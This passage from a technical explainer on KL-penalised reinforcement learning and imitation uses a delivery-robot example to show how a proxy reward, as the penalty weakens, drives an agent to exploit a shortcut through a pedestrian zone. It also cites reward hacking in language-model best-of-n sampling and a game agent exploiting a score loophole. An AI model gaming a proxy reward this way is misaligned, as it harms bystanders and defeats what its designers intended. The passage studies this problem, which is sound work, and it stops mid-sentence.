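Two outcomes with equal rewards therefore keep the expert's ratio at every β. If one outcome is k times rarer than another under the expert, it becomes the more common of the two when its extra reward exceeds β log k. The courier is early about 6.1 times less often than on time, and arriving early earns one extra point, so early arrival becomes more common than on-time arrival once β falls below 1/log 6.1, or about 0.55. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, the penalty hardly restrains the target, because an extra reward of just 0.1 multiplies the odds by e^100, roughly 10^43.

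The choice of reward matters more than the form of the penalty. With a reward of β log [desired(x)/q(x)], tilting produces any desired distribution, as long as all of its outcomes occur under the expert. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a reward of this kind to move a model exactly onto a chosen mixture of two bell curves. A reward of log q(x) instead sharpens the expert's distribution by raising it to the power 1 + 1/β.

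### The expert as prior and the reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. They study fine-tuning of language models, where the pretrained model corresponds to the expert. The pretrained model's distribution is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood of the evidence, and the tilted target is the posterior.

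With β = 1, the likelihood exp(r(x)) can be read as the probability that outcome x passes some test of being good enough, provided no reward is positive. Subtracting a large enough constant from every reward ensures this and leaves the tilted target unchanged, because Z changes by the same factor as exp(r(x)). The posterior distribution of outcomes, given that they passed, is q(x) exp(r(x))/Z, which is the tilted target. Maximising J is therefore a form of variational inference, a standard way of approximating a posterior by minimising a KL divergence from it.

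For the courier, subtracting 4 from the proxy rewards gives passing probabilities of 0.018 for a late delivery, 0.050 for one on time, 0.135 for an early one and 1 for a trip through the pedestrian zone. An inspector who kept each delivery in the courier's records with its passing probability would keep about 5 per cent of them. Two per cent of the kept deliveries would have used the zone, compared with 0.1 per cent in the full records, because the inspector keeps every zone delivery but only about one early delivery in seven.

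Korbak and colleagues argue that this reading separates the problem of choosing a distribution that describes good behaviour from the problem of getting the agent to produce it. A project can fail at either. They also argue that the method succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises reward. Maximising reward alone makes a language model repeat a few high-scoring texts, while other methods that minimise a divergence work well even though they aren't equivalent to reinforcement learning.

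That argument is stronger for a model meant to produce varied text than for an agent that makes decisions. If the reward is right and a delivery has one best route, the agent gains nothing by sometimes taking another. The case for staying near the expert then depends on the reward being wrong somewhere, and Bayes' rule does not determine how far to trust the reward. Halving β from 1 to 0.5 squares the likelihood, which counts the same evidence as two independent observations. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that learned rewards are proxies, which a trained model can exploit, and that their account offers little guidance on settings such as β.

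### Why expected reward rises as β falls

Write w for 1/β, the strength of the tilt. The mean reward under the tilted target is

M(w) = Σ q(x) r(x) exp(w r(x)) / Z(w)

The derivative of Z(w) is Σ q(x) r(x) exp(w r(x)), the numerator of M. The quotient rule then gives

dM/dw = (mean of r²) − (mean of r)² = variance of r

with both means taken under the tilted target. A variance is never negative, so mean reward never falls as β shrinks. It rises strictly unless every outcome the expert produces earns the same reward. The courier's proxy reward has a variance of 0.369, so a tilt with β = 2, or w = 0.5, should raise the mean by about 0.5 × 0.369, from 0.802 to 0.986. The exact figure is 0.994, because the variance grows along the way.

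The tilted target also has the smallest KL divergence from the expert of any distribution with the same mean reward. If another distribution with that mean reward had a smaller divergence, its J would be higher, which is impossible because the tilted target maximises J. Dymetman gives the more general result that any distribution with a higher mean reward than the tilted target must be further from the expert.

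Pinsker's inequality, which limits the loss from imperfect matching, limits this gain in the same way:

mean reward of agent − mean reward of expert ≤ (r_max − r_min) √(KL/2)

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to unbounded rewards whose distribution under the expert has tails no heavier than a bell curve's. The gain is then at most √(2σ²KL), where σ measures the spread of those tails. For a given KL, this limit depends only on the reward and the expert, so a better training algorithm cannot beat it.

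The square root helps explain why mean reward grows roughly in proportion to √KL when engineers train language models on human preferences, an observation that Korbak and colleagues listed as unexplained. For a small tilt, the gain is about w times the variance, and the KL divergence is about w²/2 times the variance. Eliminating w gives a gain of about √(2 × variance × KL). For the courier at β = 2, this approximation gives a gain of 0.190, close to the actual gain of 0.192. The Pinsker bound allows a gain of up to 0.63.

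None of this applies to true value unless true value is the reward in the exponent. If v is the true value, the same differentiation gives

d(mean of v)/dw = covariance of v and r

again under the tilted target. A stronger tilt helps only while outcomes with higher proxy rewards tend to have higher true values, and tilting changes which outcomes dominate that comparison.

### The delivery example

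At β = 1, the weights exp(r) for the four outcomes are 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 54.6. Multiplying them by the courier's probabilities gives 0.300, 1.631, 0.732 and 0.055, which add up to 2.717. Dividing each product by that sum gives the third row of the table.

| β | KL from courier (nats) | Late | On time | Early | Pedestrian zone | Mean proxy reward | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
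| Infinite (the courier) | 0 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.192 | 0.632 | 0.172 | 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.110 | 0.600 | 0.269 | 0.020 | 1.22 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 1.57 | 0.023 | 0.338 | 0.412 | 0.227 | 2.07 | −3.38 |
| Approaching 0 | 6.91 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.00 | −20.00 |

The proxy reward improves in every row, but true value peaks at about 0.883, near β = 1.76, and drops below the courier's average at about β = 1.06, where the robot is only 0.19 nats from the courier. At first the tilt mostly turns late deliveries into early ones, and this benefit outweighs the harm from the few extra trips through the zone. But the zone's weight grows as exp(4/β), so the harm soon outweighs the benefit as β falls. The covariance between proxy reward and true value is 0.29 for the courier and −0.83 at β = 1.

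At β = 2, the best setting, the robot beats the courier on average true value but uses the pedestrian zone almost five times as often, which the average alone doesn't show. If the designers had been able to put true value in the exponent, β = 1 would have given a mean of 1.16 and almost no trips through the zone.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe the same rise and fall for best-of-n sampling, where a model produces n answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. As n grows, proxy reward keeps rising, while true quality can peak and then decline. Sampling directly from the tilted target would require a sum over every possible text, so they propose a practical substitute, a variant of best-of-n that draws n at random.

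The tilted target has the smallest KL divergence from the expert's distribution for a given mean proxy reward, but this does not guarantee the highest true value. In the delivery example, ordinary best-of-n sampling is safer. Picking the highest-scoring of four courier deliveries gives a mean proxy reward of 1.34, a mean true value of 1.25 and a pedestrian-zone rate of 0.4 per cent. The tilted target with the same mean proxy reward has a smaller KL divergence from the courier's distribution (0.36 nats against 0.45), but its mean true value is 0.46 and it uses the zone in 3.7 per cent of deliveries. Picking from four can make an outcome at most four times as common as it is for the courier, whereas this tilt makes use of the zone 37 times as common.

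### Outcomes the expert never produces

Tilting can only redistribute probability among outcomes that the expert already produces, because multiplying zero by exp(r/β) still gives zero. If no courier has ever used the new towpath, the tilted target gives it no probability, however high its reward.

Tilting also doesn't remove any of the expert's possible outcomes while β is above zero. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with a pass/fail reward, a KL penalty in either direction keeps the best achievable pass rate below 100 per cent. Failures disappear only in the limit as β approaches zero, where the tilted target becomes the expert's distribution restricted to outcomes with the highest reward, which Dymetman calls the filtered model.

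Language models give every text a positive probability, so strictly no answer is ruled out, but in practice a sufficiently rare one never turns up during training. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares a base model with ProRL, a version trained with prolonged reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. On hard graph-colouring problems, the trained model answered 96 per cent correctly in one attempt, against 12 per cent for the base model. On a leg-counting task, the trained model solved 28 per cent in one attempt and the base model 4 per cent, but with 1,024 attempts the base model solved 40 per cent and the trained model 30. Training made some new problems solvable, but mostly it made answers that the base model could already find much easier to obtain.

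*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) calculates how far training falls short when engineers use a fixed stock of samples from the expert and some outcomes are missing. If the missing outcomes hold a share m of the tilted target, even perfect training falls short of the best possible J by β log [1/(1 − m)]. At β = 0.5, a courier log with no trip through the pedestrian zone is missing 22.7 per cent of the tilted target, and the shortfall is 0.13. But a robot trained on that log would have a mean true value of 1.50 instead of −3.38. Limiting the robot to outcomes in the log rules out the towpath, but it also rules out shortcuts that the proxy overrates.

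Rare outcomes that are as good as common ones stay rare, because equal rewards preserve the expert's ratios. GX-Chen and colleagues propose setting a reward threshold and, among the outcomes above it, raising the rewards of the rarer ones until the tilted target makes them all equally likely. In their experiments on language and chemistry models, this improved quality and variety. The method relies on accurate rewards for rare outcomes. With a threshold of 2 and β = 1, it would raise the pedestrian zone's share from 2.0 to 21.6 per cent, making it as common as ordinary early arrival.

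A fitted model of the expert can also create a limit that the expert does not have. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested this by fixing a fitted policy's average action where it earned 60 per cent of the best possible return, then narrowing only the spread of actions around it. As the spread approached zero, the KL penalty grew extremely large and learning became unstable or stopped.

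### When chance decides part of the outcome

A trajectory's probability depends on both the agent's choices and chance. Tilting multiplies that probability by exp(reward/β), which makes both good decisions and lucky events more likely. The agent cannot control luck, so it may be unable to produce the tilted distribution.

For example, a courier might take the road on half of all trips, for a reward of 1, and try the ferry on the other half. The ferry is waiting half the times the courier tries it, for a reward of 2, and has already left the other half, for a reward of −1. The ferry is worth 0.5 on average, and the courier averages 0.75 overall. Tilting the three trajectories at β = 0.5 gives a target in which 79 per cent of trips use the ferry and the ferry is almost always waiting. A robot that copied those choices would still find the ferry gone on half of its ferry trips, and would average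 0.61, less than the courier.

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) traces the error to an assumption that the agent can alter the environment's behaviour, subject to a penalty. Such an agent would take risks and then remove the bad results. The remedy is to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and let only the agent's choices vary. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) makes the same correction, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, calls the error optimism bias.

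With the ferry's timetable fixed, the KL penalty applies only to the robot's choice, and each choice is scored by its average reward. The road gets a weight of exp(1/0.5) and the ferry exp(0.5/0.5), so the best robot takes the road 73 per cent of the time and averages 0.87. Its distribution is also the reachable one with the smallest KL(agent || tilted target), as Dymetman's identity requires. The objective J is correct, but it is a mistake to read actions off the tilted target, as engineers would do if they kept the courier's luckiest trips and trained a robot to copy them.

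A similar difficulty arises when the model is too simple to represent the tilted target. Dymetman considers the 27 sequences of three symbols from an alphabet of three, and rewards the nine whose first and last symbols match. The agent's choice of each symbol depends only on the one before it, so it has no memory of how the sequence began. At β = 0.1 it puts 97 per cent of its probability on a single sequence of three identical symbols, which earns the reward without any memory, whereas the tilted target spreads its probability over all nine rewarded sequences.

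### Other divergences

Designers can change the divergence in two places, with different effects. One is the measure they use to fit the agent to a fixed target. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) tested four measures on thirteen language-model tasks, mostly with GPT-2 models and with targets that included tilted ones. The choice of measure mattered because the models were generally not flexible enough to match the target exactly. Reverse KL gave high scores and little variety, and forward KL gave the opposite. The Jensen–Shannon divergence was a good compromise in every comparison of score and variety. Forward KL often did worse than the other measures even when forward KL was the measure of success, probably because its training signal was so noisy.

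The other place is the penalty itself, and a change there alters the target. An f-divergence has the form Σ q(x) f(p(x)/q(x)), where f is convex and f(1) = 0. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) shows that, under some conditions on f, the best distribution is

p(x) = q(x) g([r(x) − c]/β)

where g is the inverse of the derivative of f, and c makes the probabilities add up to 1. For reverse KL, the penalty in J, g is an exponential. For Pearson's chi-squared divergence, with f(u) = (u − 1)², it is a straight line. A forward KL penalty, KL(expert || agent), gives βq(x)/(Λ − r(x)), where the constant Λ exceeds every reward the expert can earn. That expression rises very steeply as r(x) approaches Λ.

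The table compares the three penalties in the delivery example, with β set so that each gives a mean proxy reward of 1.06.

| Penalty | β | Share of trips through the pedestrian zone | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 3.0 | 4.7% | −0.07 |
| Reverse KL | 1.5 | 0.8% | 0.88 |
| Chi-squared | 0.70 | 0.3% | 0.99 |

The chi-squared penalty does best here because it heavily penalizes making a rare outcome many times more common. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes it for this reason, as a remedy for agents that exploit errors in a learned reward. The chi-squared penalty can also give some outcomes a probability of exactly zero, so the robot would never be late if β were below 0.40. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) notes that penalties of this general kind can have this effect.

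Forward KL does worst. GX-Chen and colleagues show that its target can also include an outcome the expert never produces, if the reward for that outcome is high enough. At β = 3, forward KL would send 27 per cent of deliveries down a shortcut with a proxy reward of 5 that no courier had ever taken, while reverse KL and chi-squared would send none. If only the courier's four outcomes are available, all three penalties send every delivery through the pedestrian zone as β approaches zero, because the proxy reward is highest there.

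## What happens when a task reward is added to matching in practice?

Engineers can calculate a tilted target for four delivery outcomes, but a walking robot has far too many possible trajectories to list. So they let the robot practise, and reward it both for doing the task and for resembling the expert. The behaviour the robot learns depends on how they combine the two rewards, and on whether they keep the reward for resemblance until the end of training.

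### The training loop

Most hybrid methods add a task reward to the alternating training that GAIL uses. The agent runs its current policy and records the states it visits and the task reward it earns. A classifier scores how much each step resembles the expert's behaviour, and the program adds this score to the task reward. A reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the policy to increase this total. The classifier then trains on the new recordings, and the steps repeat.

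Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, used this loop to animate simulated characters. AMP stands for Adversarial Motion Priors. The expert data were motion-capture clips and hand-made animations, which show how a body moves but not which commands would produce the movement. The classifier therefore looks at pairs of successive states. Training pushes its output D towards 1 for pairs from the clips and towards −1 for pairs from the agent, and the style reward is

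r_style = max[0, 1 − (D − 1)²/4]

The total reward is half the task reward plus half the style reward. The style reward is 1 for a movement that looks exactly like the clips and 0 for one that looks entirely artificial. If the agent matched the clips perfectly, the best possible classifier would output 0 everywhere, and the style reward would be 0.75 at each step. Training a character took 100 to 300 million steps, or 30 to 140 hours on 16 processor cores.

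The classifier helps least at the start of training. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) explains that an untrained agent often visits states the expert never visited, so the classifier can easily tell the agent's states from the expert's, and its score barely changes when the agent improves a little. Peng and colleagues trained their classifier with a squared error partly to avoid this. They also penalised steep changes in its output around the clips, which mattered most for keeping training stable.

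### A fixed weight, a fading weight or a limit on distance

The simplest way to combine the task reward and the matching term is a weighted sum with fixed weights. The agent then settles on a compromise between the two. At the policy with the highest task reward, a small step towards the expert loses almost no reward but usually reduces the divergence, so it raises the sum. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance* (Jing, Ma and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument formally and concludes that a permanent matching term can stop an agent from reaching the best policy when the expert is imperfect. With a reverse KL penalty, the compromise is the tilted target, or the closest the agent can get to it.

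Jing and colleagues treat the pull towards the expert as a defect, which is reasonable if the task reward is correct. In the delivery example the reward is wrong, and the pull limits how far the robot exploits the error.

Fading out the weight on matching removes the pull towards the expert. The survey *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (2023) describes DAPG, which first clones the expert and then multiplies the weight on the demonstrations by a constant factor at every update. With a factor of 0.95, the weight falls below 1 per cent of its starting value within 100 updates. The reasoning is that the expert's actions are at least as good as the agent's early in training, but would hold the agent back once it has caught up. If training succeeds, the agent converges to whatever maximises the task reward. It may still resemble the expert because it started nearby,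 but nothing in the objective keeps it there. For the delivery robot, fading the weight on a KL penalty means lowering β towards zero, which ends with every delivery going through the pedestrian zone.

Designers can also cap the distance from the expert and let the agent maximise task reward within the cap. *Trajectory-Oriented Policy Optimization with Sparse Rewards* (2024) approximates this with a penalty that is zero until the distance exceeds a tolerance δ. If the highest-reward policy lies within the tolerance, the agent can reach it and the expert's data no longer affect the result. If that policy lies further away, the agent stops at the boundary and the result still depends on the expert's data.

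For the courier, a cap of 0.05 nats gives the same robot as a penalty with β = 2. If the company then doubles every speed score, the robot with the cap does not change, but the robot with the fixed penalty behaves as if β had fallen to 1. It moves to 0.22 nats from the courier and uses the pedestrian zone in 2 per cent of deliveries instead of 0.5 per cent.

A cap large enough to allow the improvement designers want can also allow behaviour they do not want. A robot that always arrives early without using the zone is 2.31 nats from the courier. If designers set the cap at 2.31 nats and reward speed, the robot uses the zone in about 35 per cent of deliveries.

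Jing and colleagues prove that some finite tolerance always includes the best policy. They multiply the tolerance by 1 + ε after every update rather than fixing it in advance, so with ε = 0.01 it doubles about every 70 updates. An agent that starts outside the limit ignores the task reward and moves towards the expert until it is inside. Eventually the limit becomes too loose to restrict anything. *Self-Imitation Learning from Demonstrations* (2022) fairly describes such a loosening limit as a way to guide exploration, since it helps the agent find rewards but does not restrain the finished policy.

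### Early results against pure imitation and pure reward

Guided exploration was also the purpose of Policy Optimization from Demonstrations, or POfD. Kang, Jie and Feng (2018), in *Policy Optimization with Demonstrations*, wanted to train robots that receive a reward only occasionally, such as one point each time they move forward by a set distance. An untrained robot may never earn that point by chance. Their objective is

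expected return − λ₁ × JS(agent, expert)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures. They also add a small bonus for randomness. In practice, a classifier estimates the probability D that a state-action pair came from the agent, and the agent receives the task reward minus λ₁ log D. Pairs that look like the expert's have a low D and therefore earn a larger bonus.

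Kang and colleagues assume that early in training the expert's actions are better than the agent's by some margin. They prove that staying close to the expert then improves the guaranteed progress of each update. This guarantee no longer applies once the agent has overtaken the expert. They expect the agent to explore on its own by then, although their algorithm keeps λ₁ constant.

They tested POfD on eight control tasks, usually with a single demonstration from a deliberately undertrained agent. The table gives average returns on four of them. The middle column shows results for TRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, trained with detailed feedback at every step, whereas POfD received only occasional rewards.

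| Task | Demonstration | TRPO with detailed feedback | POfD with occasional reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 794 | 3,571 | 3,652 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,828 | 4,463 | 4,771 |
| Walker2d | 1,701 | 6,717 | 7,687 |
| Humanoid | 2,800 | 9,575 | 9,823 |

TRPO with only the occasional reward failed on all of these tasks except HalfCheetah, where it began to improve late. Pure imitation with GAIL generally did no better than the demonstration, and on Humanoid it did worse. On Walker2d, combining the two earned 4.5 times the demonstrator's return, although neither method worked alone.

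An agent that can improve this much is only loosely tied to its expert. One reason may be that the Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, which limits the penalty for even a complete departure from the expert. In the delivery example, a Jensen–Shannon penalty with a weight of 2 would let the robot use the pedestrian zone in 95 per cent of deliveries, whereas a reverse KL penalty with the same weight would keep it to 0.5 per cent. Kang and colleagues would not have noticed such a problem, because they measured only return. They did calculate return with the simulator's original detailed reward, which the POfD agents had not trained on in most tasks, but that reward favoured much the same behaviour as the training reward.

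Peng and colleagues tied their agents more closely to the expert, but for a different purpose. They wanted characters to do new tasks in the style of recorded clips, so the clips did not need to show the task. In one experiment, the clips showed people walking or punching, but no clip showed both. The character learned to walk up to a target and punch it, and scored 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another character learned to roll out of a forward fall, which no clip showed. These agents went beyond their experts by combining recorded movements in new ways.

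However, the movements a character is trained to match limit how well it can do the task. When the task was to move in a given direction at speeds between 1 and 5 metres per second, a character trained on walking, jogging and running clips scored 0.90. One trained only on walking clips scored 0.46 and never ran, even when the task reward required it. One trained only on running clips scored 0.63, because it could not slow down enough. A permanent matching term can therefore limit performance considerably, as Jing and colleagues argue.

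Characters trained on task reward alone did about as well on the tasks, but moved much less naturally. Characters trained on style alone copied most single clips closely, with an average joint error of 3 centimetres for walking, but one attempting a front flip shuffled forward to avoid falling. Peng and colleagues also report that with large and varied datasets the agent tends to imitate only a few of the recorded behaviours, and may ignore others that would suit the task better.

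They suggest that natural movement is valuable to robots partly because it tends to be safe and save energy. Their experiments measured task score and similarity to the clips, but not safety or energy use. The training program ended most attempts when any part of the body except the feet touched the ground, so the characters had a reason to avoid falling that was separate from the clips and the task reward.

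### Improving flow-matching policies

Many recent robot policies generate a whole sequence of actions at once. A flow-matching policy starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts it in directions learned from demonstrations, until the noise becomes a plausible sequence. Pfrommer, Huang and Sojoudi (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Flow-Matching Policies*, ask how a reward can improve such a policy when its demonstrations are imperfect. They separate two shortcomings:

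variation = best reward within the expert's range − average reward of the policy

coverage = best possible reward − best reward within the expert's range

They call the coverage gap support suboptimality. The courier's best outcome is worth 2, so a policy that copies the courier has a variation gap of 2 − 0.778 = 1.222 in true value. If the unused towpath were worth 3, the coverage gap would be 1. Like tilting, reweighting the courier's deliveries can close only the variation gap.

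Pfrommer and colleagues deal with variation by giving each recorded sequence a weight of exp(α × reward) during training. In the ideal case, one round with α = 1/β produces the tilted target. The new policy then generates more data, and training reweights those data too. After E rounds that train only on the latest policy's output, the distribution is proportional to

q(x) exp(E × α × reward)

so each round weakens the tie to the expert. If a delivery robot starts with β = 2, it uses the pedestrian zone in 0.5 per cent of deliveries after one round, 2 per cent after two and 23 per cent after four. Pfrommer and colleagues keep the old data and add new data to it, which slows the drift. They also regard the end point, a policy that always produces the highest-reward sequence for its situation, as desirable in robotics.

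To close the coverage gap, they add smooth random bumps to the action sequences, which lets the agent try movements the expert never made. They also test a version of GRPO, an algorithm that generates a group of sequences for the same situation and gives more weight to those that score above the group's average. A second network, trained on the rewards of sequences the robot has already tried, predicts the scores so that the robot doesn't have to carry out every sequence.

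The experiments used a simulated unicycle that had to reach random points in a two-metre square. The demonstrator chose its speed and steering strength at random, and its attempts varied greatly in quality. Pure imitation performed about as well as the demonstrator. Both reward-based methods did better on all six reward functions, and GRPO's cost was generally 50 to 85 per cent lower than that of pure imitation.

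One reward function also favored stopping at the destination. The demonstrator always aimed for a steady speed and never braked to a halt. Without the random bumps, both methods left the unicycle moving at the end. With large bumps, GRPO learned to brake almost to a halt, a skill missing from the demonstrations.

Pfrommer and colleagues report only reward. Their method for correcting errors raises a safety problem that cannot show up on a simulated unicycle. The predicted scores can be too high for unfamiliar actions, and the policy then moves towards those actions. The program collects new attempts and retrains the predictor only when measured performance stops improving, so the robot has already carried out the overrated actions by the time they are corrected. A delivery robot would have to drive through the pedestrian zone before the error was corrected, and if its reward were the speed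 score, the new data would support driving there again.

### Learning constraints from demonstrations

Demonstrations can also show an agent which shortcuts to avoid. In *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025) trained agents to tilt a board and roll a marble into a hole as fast as possible. The researchers marked some areas of the board as forbidden. The reward did not take these areas into account, but the marble stayed almost entirely out of them in the 40 demonstration games.

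Their method, SCOPIL, maximises reward and randomness while keeping KL(expert || agent) below a tolerance δ. The strength of this constraint is set by a multiplier, which rises when the agent is too far from the expert and falls when it is close enough. Designers therefore choose the tolerance, and the multiplier is adjusted during training. Unlike in the schedule of Jing and colleagues, the tolerance stays fixed, and the constraint applies until the end of training.

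In the simplest maze, SCOPIL averaged 0.087 violations per game, compared with 1.99 for an agent trained on reward alone and 1.54 for one that first tried to infer a cost function from the demonstrations. The tradeoff was a lower reward, −13.5 compared with −11.3 for the reward-only agent. With a second set of demonstrations for the same maze, which went around an obstacle on both sides, SCOPIL scored −16.2 with 0.025 violations per game. The demonstrators had averaged −18.3, so the agent earned a higher reward than its experts while rarely breaking the rule they had demonstrated.

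In a harder maze with nine constraints, SCOPIL averaged 1.71 violations per game and earned slightly less than the demonstrators. All the tests began from the same positions as the demonstrations, which favours the method. The constraint compares the agent's actions with the expert's only in states from the demonstrations, so nothing directly limits what the agent does if the marble rolls somewhere new.

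### Matching one dataset while staying near another

Sometimes a robot can't practise at all, because mistakes are expensive or dangerous. Engineers may then have a few good demonstrations and a much larger collection of mixed quality. A method called DemoDICE uses both. In the notation of Chu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning*, it maximises

−KL(d || d_E) − α KL(d || d_U)

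where d is the agent's occupancy measure, d_E the expert's and d_U that of the whole collection. The expert term tells the agent what to aim for. The other term keeps it near behaviour for which it has data, since it has no chance to find out what happens elsewhere.

For single outcomes, the best distribution is a weighted geometric mean, proportional to [q_E(x) q_U(x)^α]^(1/(1+α)). Suppose a faster courier is late in 5 per cent of deliveries, on time in 60, early in 34 and in the pedestrian zone in 1, with a mean true value of 1.08. If the larger collection comes almost entirely from the original courier, setting α to 1 gives a robot that uses the zone in 0.35 per cent of deliveries and has a mean true value of 0.99. It is safer than the faster courier but worse on average. A geometric mean can beat both sources when they fail in different ways. If one courier is sometimes late but never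 damages parcels, and another sometimes damages parcels but is never late, the mean gives both mistakes zero probability.

In longer tasks, DemoDICE first trains a classifier to estimate log(d_E/d_U), which serves as the reward. It then solves for a value for each state, so that the chosen occupancy measure obeys the environment's transition rules. The agent clones the recorded actions, weighting each state-action pair according to these values. The weight α never decreases, so the agent stays close to the collection even where the collection is poor. *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching* (2023) proposes a looser constraint for that case. *CEIL* (2023) describes a related method, SMODICE, that matches only the expert's states and so requires no records of the expert's actions.

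*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) replaces the divergence from the second dataset with a stricter but narrower rule. The demonstrations come from a fast expert who may be unsafe and a safe expert who may be slow. The agent matches the fast expert as closely as it can, using only state-action pairs that the safe expert might also produce. It does not have to match how often the safe expert produces them, so it need not become slow. The fast demonstrations serve in place of a task reward, and training uses no scores for speed or safety.

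Seo and colleagues did measure safety, testing the method on 38 simulated tasks that each limit the average cost of unsafe behaviour. Every method received ten fast and ten safe demonstrations, and those that could use unlabelled data also received the full collection of it. The two DemoDICE versions in the table train on different data, but both match the fast expert while a KL penalty keeps them near the safe one.

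| Method | Tasks within the safety limit | Tasks with the best return among safe methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the fast expert | 5 | 1 |
| DemoDICE, trained on all data | 12 | 5 |
| DemoDICE, trained on safe data | 32 | 9 |
| DexDICE | 31 | 19 |

DemoDICE trained on safe data was about as safe as DexDICE, but its average return was lower in all three groups of tasks. This supports the claim that a KL penalty makes an agent copy the safe expert's slowness along with its caution. DexDICE performed poorly when it had only two safe demonstrations, or when almost none of the fast demonstrations were also safe.

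The researchers also trained a wheeled robot to drive around two obstacles, using recordings of a person steering with a joystick. DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials, took 16.9 seconds on average and never came too close to an obstacle. A robot that cloned only the careful drives took 36.0 seconds, reached the goal eight times and spent 3.8 per cent of its time too close to an obstacle, so imitating a safe expert was not enough to make the robot safe. Ten trials without a violation are encouraging, but they are statistically compatible with a violation rate as high as a quarter.

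Seo and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, an ideal version of their policy never enters the unsafe region, with high probability. The proof assumes that everything the safe expert does is safe, which would be false for a courier who used the pedestrian zone once in a thousand deliveries. It also does not cover the policy that drives the robot, which draws its actions from a bell curve and so gives every action some probability. Replacing each proposed action with the nearest permitted one reduces the problem considerably, but the robot may still reach a state in which the safe data contain no permitted action.

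## Can the target be extrapolated beyond the expert?

A task reward specifies which of the expert's outcomes an agent should favour, but somebody has to supply it. Designers can get a similar signal from behaviour alone if they also have records of someone worse than the expert. Suppose a novice courier is late in 60 per cent of deliveries and an expert courier in 30 per cent. If the change from novice to expert is an improvement, a robot that continues it might be late less often than either courier. This extrapolation gets past the matching ceiling by assuming that whatever distinguishes the expert from the weaker reference is good, which the expert's records can't confirm.

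### Ranking noisy copies of the expert

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, produced the weaker behaviour themselves. Their method, D-REX, trains a clone to imitate the expert's actions, then runs the clone but replaces each action with a random one with probability ε. As ε rises from 0 to 1, performance falls from roughly the expert's level to chance. D-REX ranks every trajectory made with a lower ε above every trajectory made with a higher one, so nobody has to judge them. An earlier method, T-REX, needed demonstrations that were already ranked.

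A neural network then learns a reward for each state. If trajectories i and j have total predicted rewards R_i and R_j, and j had less noise, training increases

exp(R_j) / [exp(R_i) + exp(R_j)]

which pushes R_j above R_i. States that appear mainly in noisy trajectories end up with low rewards. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a new agent to maximise the learned reward, and nothing in that reward penalises distance from the expert.

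Brown and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator. They write the learned reward as a weighted sum of features of the state, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The new agent is certain to have a higher true return than the demonstrator if

best possible return − demonstrator's return > feature gap + 2 × (largest reward error)/(1 − γ)

The feature gap is the largest difference between any feature's discounted total under the new agent and under the best policy. The largest reward error is the biggest difference between learned and true reward in any state. Under this condition, a poor demonstrator is easier to beat than a good one, but the condition is very demanding. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in one state adds 2 to the right-hand side, so a single state whose learned reward is far too high can void the guarantee. Designers also can't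 check the condition unless they know the true reward.

The researchers tested D-REX on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, with demonstrations from partly trained agents. In eight of the nine tasks, the new agent outscored the best demonstration. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, it scored 973, against 188 for the best demonstration, and on the racing game Enduro it scored 248, against 134. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14. Each figure comes from the best of three training runs, which overstates how well the method typically performs.

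On Q*bert the agent scored 22,544 against 850 by exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. The tests used the game's score as the true reward, so exploiting it counted as a success.

A ranking by noise shows only that the expert is better than chance. If random driving rarely leads into the pedestrian zone, the courier's occasional shortcut through it becomes rarer as noise increases. The fitted reward would then favour the shortcut along with the courier's real skills.

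### Writing imitation as a reward

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, found a more direct method that needs no separate reward network. They worked with language models, where researchers usually call the expert a teacher and the agent a student. Write p for the agent's outcome distribution, q for the expert's and q₀ for the weaker reference's. Adding and subtracting log q₀ inside the KL divergence gives

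KL(p || q) = KL(p || q₀) − Σ p(x) log [q(x)/q₀(x)]

Minimising the left side is therefore the same as maximising

Σ p(x) log [q(x)/q₀(x)] − KL(p || q₀)

This is the KL-penalised objective with β = 1, except that the penalty now measures distance from the reference. The reward is log(q/q₀), which is positive for outcomes the expert produces more often than the reference and negative for outcomes it produces less often. Plain matching thus already maximises a reward, but gives it a fixed weight of 1. Yang and colleagues multiply the reward by λ. By the same derivation as for the tilted target, the best distribution is then

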